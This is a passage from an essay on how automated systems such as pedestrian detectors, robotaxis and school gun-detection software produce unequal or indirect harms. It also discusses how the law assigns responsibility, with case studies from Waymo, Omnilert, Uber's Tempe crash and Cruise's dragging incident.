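Methods that make a network more robust can make its performance less equal. *Adversarial training* trains the network on deliberately altered images. Like certified training, it usually minimizes the average loss over all examples, which favors robustness where it is easiest to achieve.

Han Xu and colleagues showed in 2021 that adversarial training on the CIFAR-10 photographs widened the differences in accuracy between classes. The network classified cars well and cats badly, because cats resemble dogs and a small change to an image can turn one into the other. Jeet Mohapatra and colleagues found a similar problem with randomised smoothing, which can shrink the set of images that a network assigns to some classes.

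A simple model shows how a robustness requirement enlarges an existing gap. In the model, a detector reports a person when a score is above zero. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 for adults and 1 for children. An attacker or bad weather then lowers every score by 0.5.

| | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 |
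| Every score lowered by 0.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 24.2 |

The disturbance is the same for adults and children, but a larger share of children are close to the detection threshold. If children make up 3% of pedestrians, the average miss rate under attack is 7.4%, which is close to the rate for adults but far from the rate for children. Developers who publish certified accuracy should therefore report it separately for each group.

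### When a disparity is unlawful

European and British law distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. *Direct discrimination* means treating somebody less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability. It does not require intent and usually cannot be justified. A car that fails to stop because a model has labelled somebody as paralysed would come close to this definition. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A detector that applies one threshold to everybody but misses dark-skinned people more often would fall under this heading.

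A company that says it needs a fast detector to drive safely can justify unequal error rates only if it looked for alternatives and no equally fast detector with a smaller gap between groups was available at a similar price. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly for a similar omission. The force had used facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, although British public bodies have a duty to consider equality.

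Discrimination law has large gaps in its protection of people on the street. It mostly protects employees, customers and service users, including hospital patients, but a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi is not its customer. EU directives prohibit disability discrimination mainly at work and leave the rest to national law. Britain's Equality Act does not protect people under 18 from age discrimination in services, so it does not address the largest gap in error rates that researchers have measured. In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers federally funded programmes, but the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that individuals cannot sue under it over a rule that is discriminatory only in effect. An injured child would more likely rely on negligence or product liability.

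The law also lacks a suitable threshold. Li, Chen and colleagues mention the American four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from employment law that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. On average, their detectors found 56% of children and 76% of adults, a ratio of 0.74, which fails the rule. But a detector that finds 95% of children and 99% of adults has a ratio of 0.96 and passes, although it misses children five times as often as adults. For safety devices, courts and regulators should compare miss rates instead.

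Disabled people also have a right to *reasonable accommodation*, which the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities defines as the adjustments a person needs in a particular case, as long as they do not impose a disproportionate or undue burden. Refusing such adjustments is discrimination even if the device treats everyone alike. For a delivery robot, an accommodation could be a button or a spoken command that makes it back away.

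Group averages cannot show what an individual needs. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) analyses 8,883 judgements by people with canes, walkers, wheelchairs and scooters about whether they could pass obstacles shown in photographs. At least 80% of people using the same aid agreed in only 36 of 260 cases. A robot that leaves the gap an average wheelchair user needs will still block wheelchair users who need a wider one.

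### Repairs and their costs

Developers can give a detector better data on groups it has rarely seen, but this can narrow one gap in error rates while widening another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained a general detector further on pedestrian images. At a threshold of 0.75, the extra misses for pedestrians with straight legs fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, while the extra misses for people seen from the side, compared with people seen from behind, rose from 7.7 to 11.5. Developers therefore have to measure all the groups again after each attempt. Collecting the data also requires consent and money, and people with rare disabilities may have to take part repeatedly.

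*Worst-group training* changes the goal. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples. Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues studied a method in 2019 that minimises the error of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L_g for its average error on group g. During training, the method puts more emphasis on groups with high errors. Sagawa and colleagues found that large networks also need strong limits on how closely they fit the training data. Otherwise they memorize every training example, the errors of all groups fall to almost zero, and the method has nothing left to correct, even though the networks still perform badly on new images from some groups.

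Suppose the two kinds of training produce these detectors, and children make up 3% of 100,000 encounters:

| | Adults missed | Children missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2% (1,940) | 12% (360) | 2,300 |
| Worst-group training | 4% (3,880) | 7% (210) | 4,090 |

In this example, the second detector finds 150 more children and misses 1,940 more adults. Few people would accept that exchange if every miss were equally dangerous. It is easier to defend if tracking later detects most of the additional missed adults while the missed children stay undetected, so the comparison again depends on what happens over a whole encounter. A developer can also cap the adult miss rate and reduce the children's rate as far as the cap allows. The method needs group labels for the training images and does not protect unlabelled groups.

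Lowering the confidence threshold takes less work. For Cascade R-CNN in the posture study, removing a threshold of 0.75 cut the overall miss rate from 10.8% to 1.2%. It also reduced the gap between side views, which were missed more often, and back views from 4.1 to 0.4 percentage points. But a lower threshold causes more false alarms, which make a car brake for shadows. The car could use a low threshold near schools and a higher one on motorways.

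A different sensor can remove the cause of a gap in error rates. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a pilot study, found that a prototype using lasers instead of light-emitting diodes gave almost the same readings for dark and light skin. The FDA has not approved the prototype, and hospitals would have to replace devices that work well for many patients. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) explores using cameras that record body heat at traffic lights. These cameras work in the dark and reveal less about who somebody is, but a person may stand out less from the road on a hot day.

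A company can also restrict where, when or how fast the device operates. This requires no new technology and can start at once. In the example with the 1.2-metre child, slowing the car by two metres per second, to 15 metres per second, would let it stop in time even if the detector still recognises the child late. Trips would take slightly longer. Withdrawing the service from streets near a rehabilitation centre would also prevent collisions with wheelchair users there, but it would deny them the rides.

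## How harm travels through other people and institutions

A device can harm people indirectly, and it may be working as its designers intended when it does. A stopped robotaxi can block a patient's ambulance, and police may search a teenager because a camera system mistook his snack for a gun. Slowing a car near children or lowering a detector's threshold protects people the device might otherwise hit, but it doesn't prevent these indirect harms.

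### A safe stop in an ambulance's way

When a robotaxi encounters a situation it cannot handle, it usually stops. Stopping protects its passengers and the people in front of it but can block the street. By August 2023, San Francisco's emergency responders had reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department's count later rose to 74. According to Koopman and Widen, nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents harmed a person. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody can observe how a patient would have fared if the crew had arrived sooner.

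Similar incidents continued in other cities. In Austin, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) classes this as a harm, but officials said the brief obstruction did not affect response times, according to the motoring site CarPro. In late May 2026, local media in Dallas reported that a Waymo car had partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building (Carrier Management, 2026).

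On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to driverless car developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Cars had driven into emergency scenes and failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. The letter did not name any companies or specify penalties.

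The fleet may still free more ambulances than it delays. Waymo's published figures imply about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and many of those crashes would have required an ambulance. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found the cars reduce the risks of human driving but disrupt emergency services in new ways. A net benefit would be a good reason to keep the cars and fix the blocking, but it would not help a patient waiting for a delayed ambulance, so blocking needs its own safety constraint.

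### A power cut and a queue for help

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. If both figures come from the same data, the number of cars was probably smaller, since one car can stop several times.

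In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a Waymo car by hand. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars that had stopped because of the power cut blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused it. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road (Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)).

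Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car can request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. Smart Cities Dive reports that, according to Waymo, these requests overwhelmed its staff. Each request was a sensible precaution for a single car, but too many cars made them at once.

A small model shows how quickly this happens. Suppose N cars are driving in the dark area, each reaches a signal after Z minutes of driving and asks for help, and the staff can answer c requests a minute. Once there is a queue, the staff's speed determines how fast the whole fleet moves, and the wait at each signal is

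W = N/c − Z

If 50 assistants each need 30 seconds per answer, they can handle 100 requests a minute, so c is 100. With 1,000 cars and two minutes of driving between signals, each car then waits 1,000/100 − 2 = 8 minutes at every junction during a power cut. On an ordinary day, if each car asked for help once an hour, the same staff would receive about 17 requests a minute. A company could therefore have almost six times the staff it normally needs and still block the city during a power cut.

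At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had changed its software and trained more staff for emergency calls. According to SFCTA, it declined to disclose how many remote operators its fleet has or how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Without these figures, the city cannot predict what would happen in the next power cut. Rules for the operators would not make up for the missing figures, since companies' standards for remote staff vary widely, according to a survey by US Senator Markey (2026).

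Other events have stopped many cars at once. Koopman and Widen describe a line of robotaxis that stopped in 2023 because a concert elsewhere in the city had overloaded the phone network. On 4 July 2026 dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). In November the company paused its service there after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). An earthquake could combine all these conditions when people most need the streets.

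### Who waits longest in the Tenderloin

Eleven of the fire department's 74 reports, or 15%, came from around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. One of them was about a collision with a fire truck.

The Tenderloin's many emergency calls could explain this share, because a robotaxi can interfere with a crew only where both are present. If the district accounts for 10% of the city's emergency responses, and robotaxis are one and a half times as common there as elsewhere because it is downtown, then cars that behave equally well everywhere would cause about 14% of their incidents there, almost exactly the share observed. Testing this explanation would require the real figures from both the fire department and the companies.

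Even if the explanation is right, residents can fairly object. If a company's cars delay one emergency response in 1,000 in every district, people who need more ambulances still face more delays. They may also benefit less from the cars if they can seldom afford the rides. Koopman and Widen note that the companies continued to test in the district even though it was known to be vulnerable.

The high number of emergency calls in the Tenderloin probably explains most of the concentration, so the figures do not show that the cars drive worse there. But the calls are also a reason for extra care, because a car that stops in the wrong place is more likely to block emergency responders. A company that knows this and treats the district like any other exposes residents to a risk it could reduce.

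### A cancelled alert and an armed response

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with friends after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. The county's schools use Omnilert, a system that searches the images from thousands of security cameras for objects that look like guns. It flagged something in his hand. The company's monitoring staff looked at the image and forwarded it, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

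The school district's own safety staff are supposed to validate or cancel each alert and call the police only if they validate it. The timeline comes from a joint statement by the police and Baltimore County Public Schools (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police department facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
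| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that several officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the empty bag. Four students have since sued, alleging that officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

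The human review therefore worked, and it took two minutes, but the delivery of its result failed. Maryland's inspector general for education found that 15 people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department (The Banner). The principal opened the link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, which can hide the cancellation message on a phone. The principal noticed the message only after the police reported clearing the school grounds.

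Information also disappeared at each step. The complaint alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. The reviewers corrected this to "no threat". The officers heard about a person with a weapon, but not about the probability or the cancellation. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general noted that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved.

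Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software reacts to objects and movement and takes no account of race. This is weak evidence, because pedestrian detectors take no account of age either, yet they miss children far more often than adults. To test the claim, someone would have to compare false alarms per hour of footage for different groups of students. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which nobody can determine by examining the software.

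### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

Suppose a system screens a million people at school entrances, and one of them carries a gun. It detects 95% of guns and raises a false alarm for one unarmed person in 100,000, which sounds excellent. On average it produces 0.95 true alerts and 999,999/100,000 ≈ 10 false ones, so the chance that an alert is real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 10) ≈ 9%

The result depends mainly on how rare guns are and how often the system raises false alarms. A better ability to detect guns hardly changes it.

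| Screenings | True alerts per million | False alerts per million | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.95 | 10 | 9% |
| System detects every gun | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| One false alarm per million unarmed people | 0.95 | 1 | 49% |
| One person in 1,000 is armed | 950 | 10 | 99% |

The last row could describe a building where witnesses have just reported a gunman. An alert there is almost certainly real, while the same alert on a quiet evening is probably false. A software score of 90% does not account for this difference if the developer calibrated it on test images in which guns were common.

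The results in Baltimore County were worse than in the example. Matthews reports that the inspector general found the company's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that did reach the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police, so fewer than one flag in 2,500 led to a justified call. The software was not wrong in all the other cases, since some alerts showed replica guns or objects worth checking.

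A buyer who reads an error rate in a brochure also needs to ask what unit it is based on. If 9,500 cameras each supplied one image a second for eight hours a day, the software would examine about 274 million images daily. One false alarm per 100,000 images would then mean about 2,700 false alarms a day.

A school could require a higher score before the system sends an alert, but the system would then miss more guns. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit from a student injured in a January 2025 shooting that killed a 16-year-old girl at Antioch High School in Nashville. The complaint alleges that the system was running and did not detect the gunman's weapon. No court has ruled on either case.

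### When a stop becomes arbitrary

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary arrest and detention. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, interprets "arbitrary" to include detention that is unreasonable, unnecessary or disproportionate, even if national law permits it. Handcuffing someone for ten minutes can therefore violate their right to liberty.

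A 9% chance of a real gun at a school is too high to ignore, but it doesn't justify an armed stop on its own. Somebody can check the video within seconds, which usually settles the matter without detaining anyone. Armed stops made without that check fall mostly on people who have done nothing, because there are ten false alarms for every gun. The case against a stop is much clearer at Kenwood High School, where three officials had already looked and found no threat.

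American law partly supports this view. Police may briefly stop a person on reasonable suspicion, which courts have not defined as a percentage. In Florida v. J.L. (2000), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip about a young man with a gun at a bus stop did not justify searching him, and it refused to make an exception for guns. It left open whether schools may apply a lower standard. An alert also differs from an anonymous tip because it comes with an image that an officer can examine, which is a reason to require the officer to do so.

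The friends had even less to do with the alert than Allen did. In *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends that officers have separate grounds for each person they stop, so that sitting next to someone in a flagged image is not enough to justify a stop.

Harm can occur even when nobody in the chain intends it. The armed officers had heard that someone had a weapon, and the principal believed the alert was active. The groundless detention happened because the people who knew there was no threat were not in contact with the officers.

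### Robots on the pavement and passengers who leave the bus

Some devices affect people just by occupying space that people need. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, described a delivery robot blocking the kerb ramp she was heading for while she was still in the road. The robot did not touch her, so the incident would not appear in its collision record.

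Measures that suit the operator can hide how often this happens to one person. Suppose a wheelchair user meets four robots on each trip, makes two trips a day, and 99% of the robots leave her enough room. Robots then block her

4 × 2 × 365 × 0.01 ≈ 29 times a year.

If she gives up and takes another route, the robots meet her less often and the operator logs fewer conflicts. This could mean that the robots have become better at accommodating pedestrians, or that disabled people have stopped using the street. To find out which, a city has to count who uses the pavement before and after the robots arrive, and ask people who have stopped using it why they stopped.

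Robotaxis can change a city in a similar way by drawing passengers from buses and trains, as Koopman and Widen warn. Let T be the passenger-miles that move to robotaxis from public transport and C those that move from human-driven cars. With death rates b for buses, c for cars and r for robotaxis, the change in deaths is

T(r − b) − C(c − r)

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 5 deaths per billion passenger-miles for cars and 0.5 for buses. If the rate for robotaxis is 4, total deaths rise once the passenger-miles they take from buses exceed about 29% of those they take from cars. If the rate is 1, deaths rise only when robotaxis take more than eight times as many passenger-miles from buses as from cars. The shift itself would therefore be unlikely to raise total deaths if Waymo's low rate of serious crashes carries over to deaths.

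The shift from buses to robotaxis can also make bus service worse. Suppose a line loses a third of its passengers, and the operator cuts it from six buses an hour to four. The average wait rises from 5 to 7.5 minutes, and more passengers may leave. Those who stay are likely to be people who cannot afford a robotaxi or cannot get a wheelchair into one. Koopman and Widen raise the possibility that buses will lose funding but do not measure it. A city could check whether robotaxis are drawing passengers away by comparing passenger numbers on bus routes inside and outside their service area.

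### Bringing the responders into the model

Engineers can include the people who respond to a device in its control loop, with the same kind of description they would give a brake: a delay, a capacity and an error rate. The queue for remote assistants is such a model. It also yields a limit, because the wait stays below W only if

N ≤ c(Z + W)

With the earlier figures and a maximum wait of one minute, at most 300 cars can drive in the area without power. The company would have to park the other 700 while they can still move, before the queue forms. Waymo did tell its cars to pull over, but only as the blackout continued.

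For the gun detector, the model has to include everyone who receives an alert. Suppose each of 15 recipients has a one in 10,000 chance of acting on an alert after it is cancelled. Over 2,000 cancelled alerts, the expected number of needless calls to the police is 15 × 2,000/10,000 = 3. Sending alerts only to the three people who review them would reduce that to 0.6. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts. The Lawyers' Committee wants cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, and it wants dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone. This check would have caught the mistake at 7:17, no matter who had made the call.

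Koopman and Widen doubt that a car maker can analyse every hazard in a whole city. They consider it more practical to write outside harm as constraints on the car's behaviour. One of their examples is that a robotaxi leaves the travel lanes when a fire truck with its siren on is nearby, even if its software sees no risk of a collision. Another keeps a robotaxi off a street where the one ahead of it has got stuck. The first could become a formula like the one for the kerb ramp:

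G( s ≤ 100 ⇒ F[0,10] lane clear )

Here s is the distance in metres to the nearest fire truck with its siren on, and the car has ten seconds to clear the lane. The city can give the car information it lacks, and California law now provides for officials to close emergency scenes to driverless cars electronically.

Alert thresholds should depend on what happens next. Let B be the harm a response prevents if the gun is real, and H the harm it does if the alarm is false. The response is worthwhile on average if the probability p that the gun is real satisfies

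p > H/(B + H)

| Response | H compared with B | Lowest p at which to respond |
|---|---|---|
| A trained person looks at the video | 1/1,000 | 0.1% |
| An officer watches from a distance | 1/20 | 5% |
| Officers approach with guns drawn | Equal | 50% |

At 9%, the first two responses are justified and the third is not. The ratios are value judgements, and a school that gives little weight to a teenager's fear could set them to justify almost any response. The calculation therefore needs a separate constraint, such as a rule that nobody detains a student unless an officer has seen the image and has grounds to suspect that student.

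Finally, a city can measure the effects by district. A citywide average would be misleading. If San Francisco's ambulances answered 400 calls on the day of the power cut, the 40-minute delay would add only six seconds to the average response time. Counts of incidents in one district are also too small to reveal much, since 11 reports are consistent with an underlying number anywhere from about five to 20. A better measure would be how many seconds emergency vehicles spend behind stationary robotaxis per 1,000 calls in each district. Most of the necessary data already exist in the vehicles' location logs, but these are divided between the city and the robotaxi companies.

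### Where a proof about the software runs out

An engineer could have proved that Omnilert's software never sends a cancelled alert to the police. Judging by the district's timeline, that property held on 20 October. The system did nothing further after 7:06, but the police still came because someone made a phone call. The proof would not have covered that call, because it would have modelled only the software.

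Adding the phone call to the model helps with that path, but engineers have no equation that lists what people might do. The papers that Li and colleagues surveyed rarely stated assumptions about human behaviour. People also adapt to the system, so staff who see a hundred false alerts may stop looking closely at the next one, while a more accurate system may lead them to trust it without checking. Error rates measured with the old software may therefore be wrong for the new.

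Guarantees about single devices do not guarantee how the whole system will behave either. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, point out that a system can behave badly even when each component behaves well, so its effects have to be judged across the whole system. In the power cut, for example, every car was cautious but the streets were still blocked.

A guarantee also requires someone who is able to give it. Waymo controls its cars but not the fire department's routes, and the school district controls its reviewers but not the police. Each organization can make promises about its own part, such as a maximum wait for a remote assistant or a dispatch screen that shows cancellations. They would all have to share data and accept limits on what they do before anyone could promise that no ambulance will wait behind a robotaxi, or that no student will face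 a drawn gun because of a false alarm.

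## Who answers for a failure, and how it is put right

The right to an effective remedy entitles an injured person to compensation, an investigation, and an end to whatever violated her rights. An insurer can pay her without anyone finding out what caused the injury. Some people would call that a good result, because she gets money quickly and does not have to fight a company in court. Two crashes, in Tempe in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023, help show whether requiring more than payment is worthwhile.

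### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software. A safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Uber had also not programmed the software to consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross.

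| Seconds before impact | Type assigned to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, so that false alarms would not cause violent stops. The operator was supposed to act in that second, but the car did not alert her. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert, began to slow gently and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the Volvo's radar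 might have interfered with Uber's.

The published data allow a rough check of what the suppressed braking cost. At 1.2 seconds the car was travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, about 22 metres from Herzberg. Police found that it could brake at 9 metres per second squared on that road. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the impact speed would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 9 × (22 − 19.3 × 0.3)) ≈ 9 metres per second,

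or 20 mph. She might still have died, but her chances would have been much better.

Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work phone while the show played on another. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there.

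The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they asked another county to decide whether to charge the company. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" in a one-page letter that gave no reasons. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023).

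### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had only limited control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and applies the idea to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of Air France Flight 447, and Vasquez. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends it to a nurse who is blamed for not catching a medical chatbot's dangerous advice.

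Operators do sometimes fail. Vasquez broke company rules by using her phone, and if she had not, Herzberg would probably have lived. A legal commentary, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, questions whether anyone can be expected to respond instantly in such a situation, but an attentive operator would have had more time than that. Elish herself accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse.

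Her point still holds despite the objection, because more than one party can be at fault. People are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, according to the NTSB, and they get worse as the automation fails less often. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", but Uber had designed that job. Five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second operator from its cars. It had cameras pointing at the remaining operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Vasquez's lapse was therefore her own fault and also something Uber should have expected.

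Elish also describes a case in which the blame went to the manufacturer. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give several patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and by the time the press reported it, months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. In Tempe, by contrast, video of Vasquez looking down was public within days, and the police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. A remote assistant who wrongly answers "No" to a question about a school bus is in a position similar to Vasquez's, because the wrong answer is easy to find in a log and the decision to let one answer release the car is harder to see.

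*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examines how the design of such a job affects responsibility. In the study, 274 participants supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations, while an AI system limited them to six, four, two or one of the possible actions. The researchers recommend that designers give overseers the knowledge and the influence over events that moral responsibility requires. Vasquez could brake at any time, but nothing in Uber's design showed her that the software was holding the brakes back.

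Convicting an operator can also hide other responsibility gaps. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises four kinds that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish. In a culpability gap, nobody can be blamed. In gaps of moral and public accountability, nobody can explain why something happened, and in a gap of active responsibility, nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. The Tempe prosecution dealt only with culpability. The gap in active responsibility existed well before Vasquez picked up her phone, because Uber's test programme had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

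Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, not yet fully in force, shifts some of this responsibility. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for how it drives, and the company that obtained the authorisation is accountable to the regulator. The immunity would not cover a test operator like Vasquez, whose job is to supervise a prototype.

### What Cruise's car inferred and what Cruise disclosed

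On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driver fled. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses a law firm's investigation for Cruise and the technical analysis published with it to reconstruct what the robotaxi did.

The pedestrian had crossed the robotaxi's lane against the signal. While she was in it, the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would leave the lane in time. The software also predicted paths for her and a car in the next lane that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they would collide. After that collision, it lost track of her. She re-entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it struck her. Immediate braking would have avoided any contact,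 but the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped.

The software then misread the collision as a side impact. Unlike Uber's car, which had failed to brake, Cruise's car failed by carrying out its fallback, which was to pull over out of traffic. The company had faced heavy criticism for cars that blocked streets. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the robotaxi set off with the woman underneath and dragged her 20 feet. It might have continued for 100 feet if her body had not made a wheel spin, which triggered a fault mode. A side camera showed her legs the whole time. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that the car could have avoided dragging her by waiting for remote confirmation before it moved.

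By the next day, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. What others learned depended on who they were:

| Date | Audience | What Cruise disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October | City officials | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging |
| 3 October | Journalists | A video that ended at the impact |
| 3 October | California DMV | Nothing about the dragging, according to the DMV; the law firm cites internet problems during the meeting |
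| 3 October | NHTSA, meeting | No discussion of the dragging, though Cruise reportedly sent the full video |
| 3 and 11 October | NHTSA, written reports | No mention of the dragging |
| 2 November | NHTSA, written report | The dragging |

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its workforce. It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and amended four crash reports under a consent order with NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge as long as the company keeps to the agreement's terms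 (Claims Journal (2024)).

Cruise suffered far more than Uber had, but both of Cruise's penalties were for what it reported. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose, more than the crash itself, is why Cruise had to shut down its operations. No court decided in either case whether the company had taken reasonable care towards the woman its car hit.

### Whether compensation is enough

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019). Supporters of the insurance view can point out that this was the part of the aftermath that worked. The criminal case took more than five years and ended with probation for the person who had the least power over the design. New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries regardless of fault since the 1970s, and in return largely bars people from suing over them. Under a 2018 British law, an insurer first compensates the victim of a self-driving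 car accident and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Taeihagh and Lim (2018), in *Governing autonomous vehicles*, found that most other governments had not yet adopted specific measures on liability. Premiums that rise with each claim may also push companies to make their devices safer.

This is a strong case for compensating victims first and settling liability later. But an insurer can price only the risks it knows about. If Cruise's insurer had seen only the video that ended at the impact, the premium could not have reflected the danger of the pull-over manoeuvre. After the Tempe crash, Uber fixed its software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's type changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere and stopped suppressing the brakes. Uber did this after its own reviews, which suggests that self-interest can be enough to make one company correct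 its faults. Its competitors could learn from the crash in detail because the NTSB published what had gone wrong.

Compensation works worst when the harm is hard to value in money. The delivery robot that blocks a kerb ramp delays a wheelchair user by a minute, and the students handcuffed after a false gun alert may have no medical bills. If a delivery company paid ten dollars for each blocked ramp, it could treat the payment as a fee and keep blocking ramps. The United Nations principles on business and human rights therefore list apologies, sanctions and guarantees of non-repetition as forms of remedy alongside financial compensation.

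Compensation may well be enough when somebody has established the cause, the danger is gone and nobody neglected a duty. But when a company pays and nobody investigates, the accident becomes an injustice, because the next person unknowingly faces the same danger and the people who could have removed it never have to explain why they didn't.

### What a record has to contain

Investigating a failure requires data that the operator usually holds. In the Herzberg investigation, Uber gave the NTSB a comprehensive set, including a playback of the sensor recordings. Someone hit by a delivery robot has no federal agency to request the data for them. Even with an NTSB investigation, federal law would have barred Herzberg's family from using the agency's report as evidence in a damages claim, although the investigators' separate factual reports are usually admissible.

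Conventional event recorders in American cars have typically stored five seconds of speed and braking data before a crash. In Tempe, such a recorder would have missed the first radar detection. In San Francisco it would have missed the dragging, which began after the impact. To reconstruct failures like these, investigators need more:

| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data, from well before the first detection until someone has checked the scene | What the device could have detected |
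| Object types, tracks and predicted paths, including discarded ones | What the software inferred |
| Planned, suppressed and executed commands | Why the device did or did not brake |
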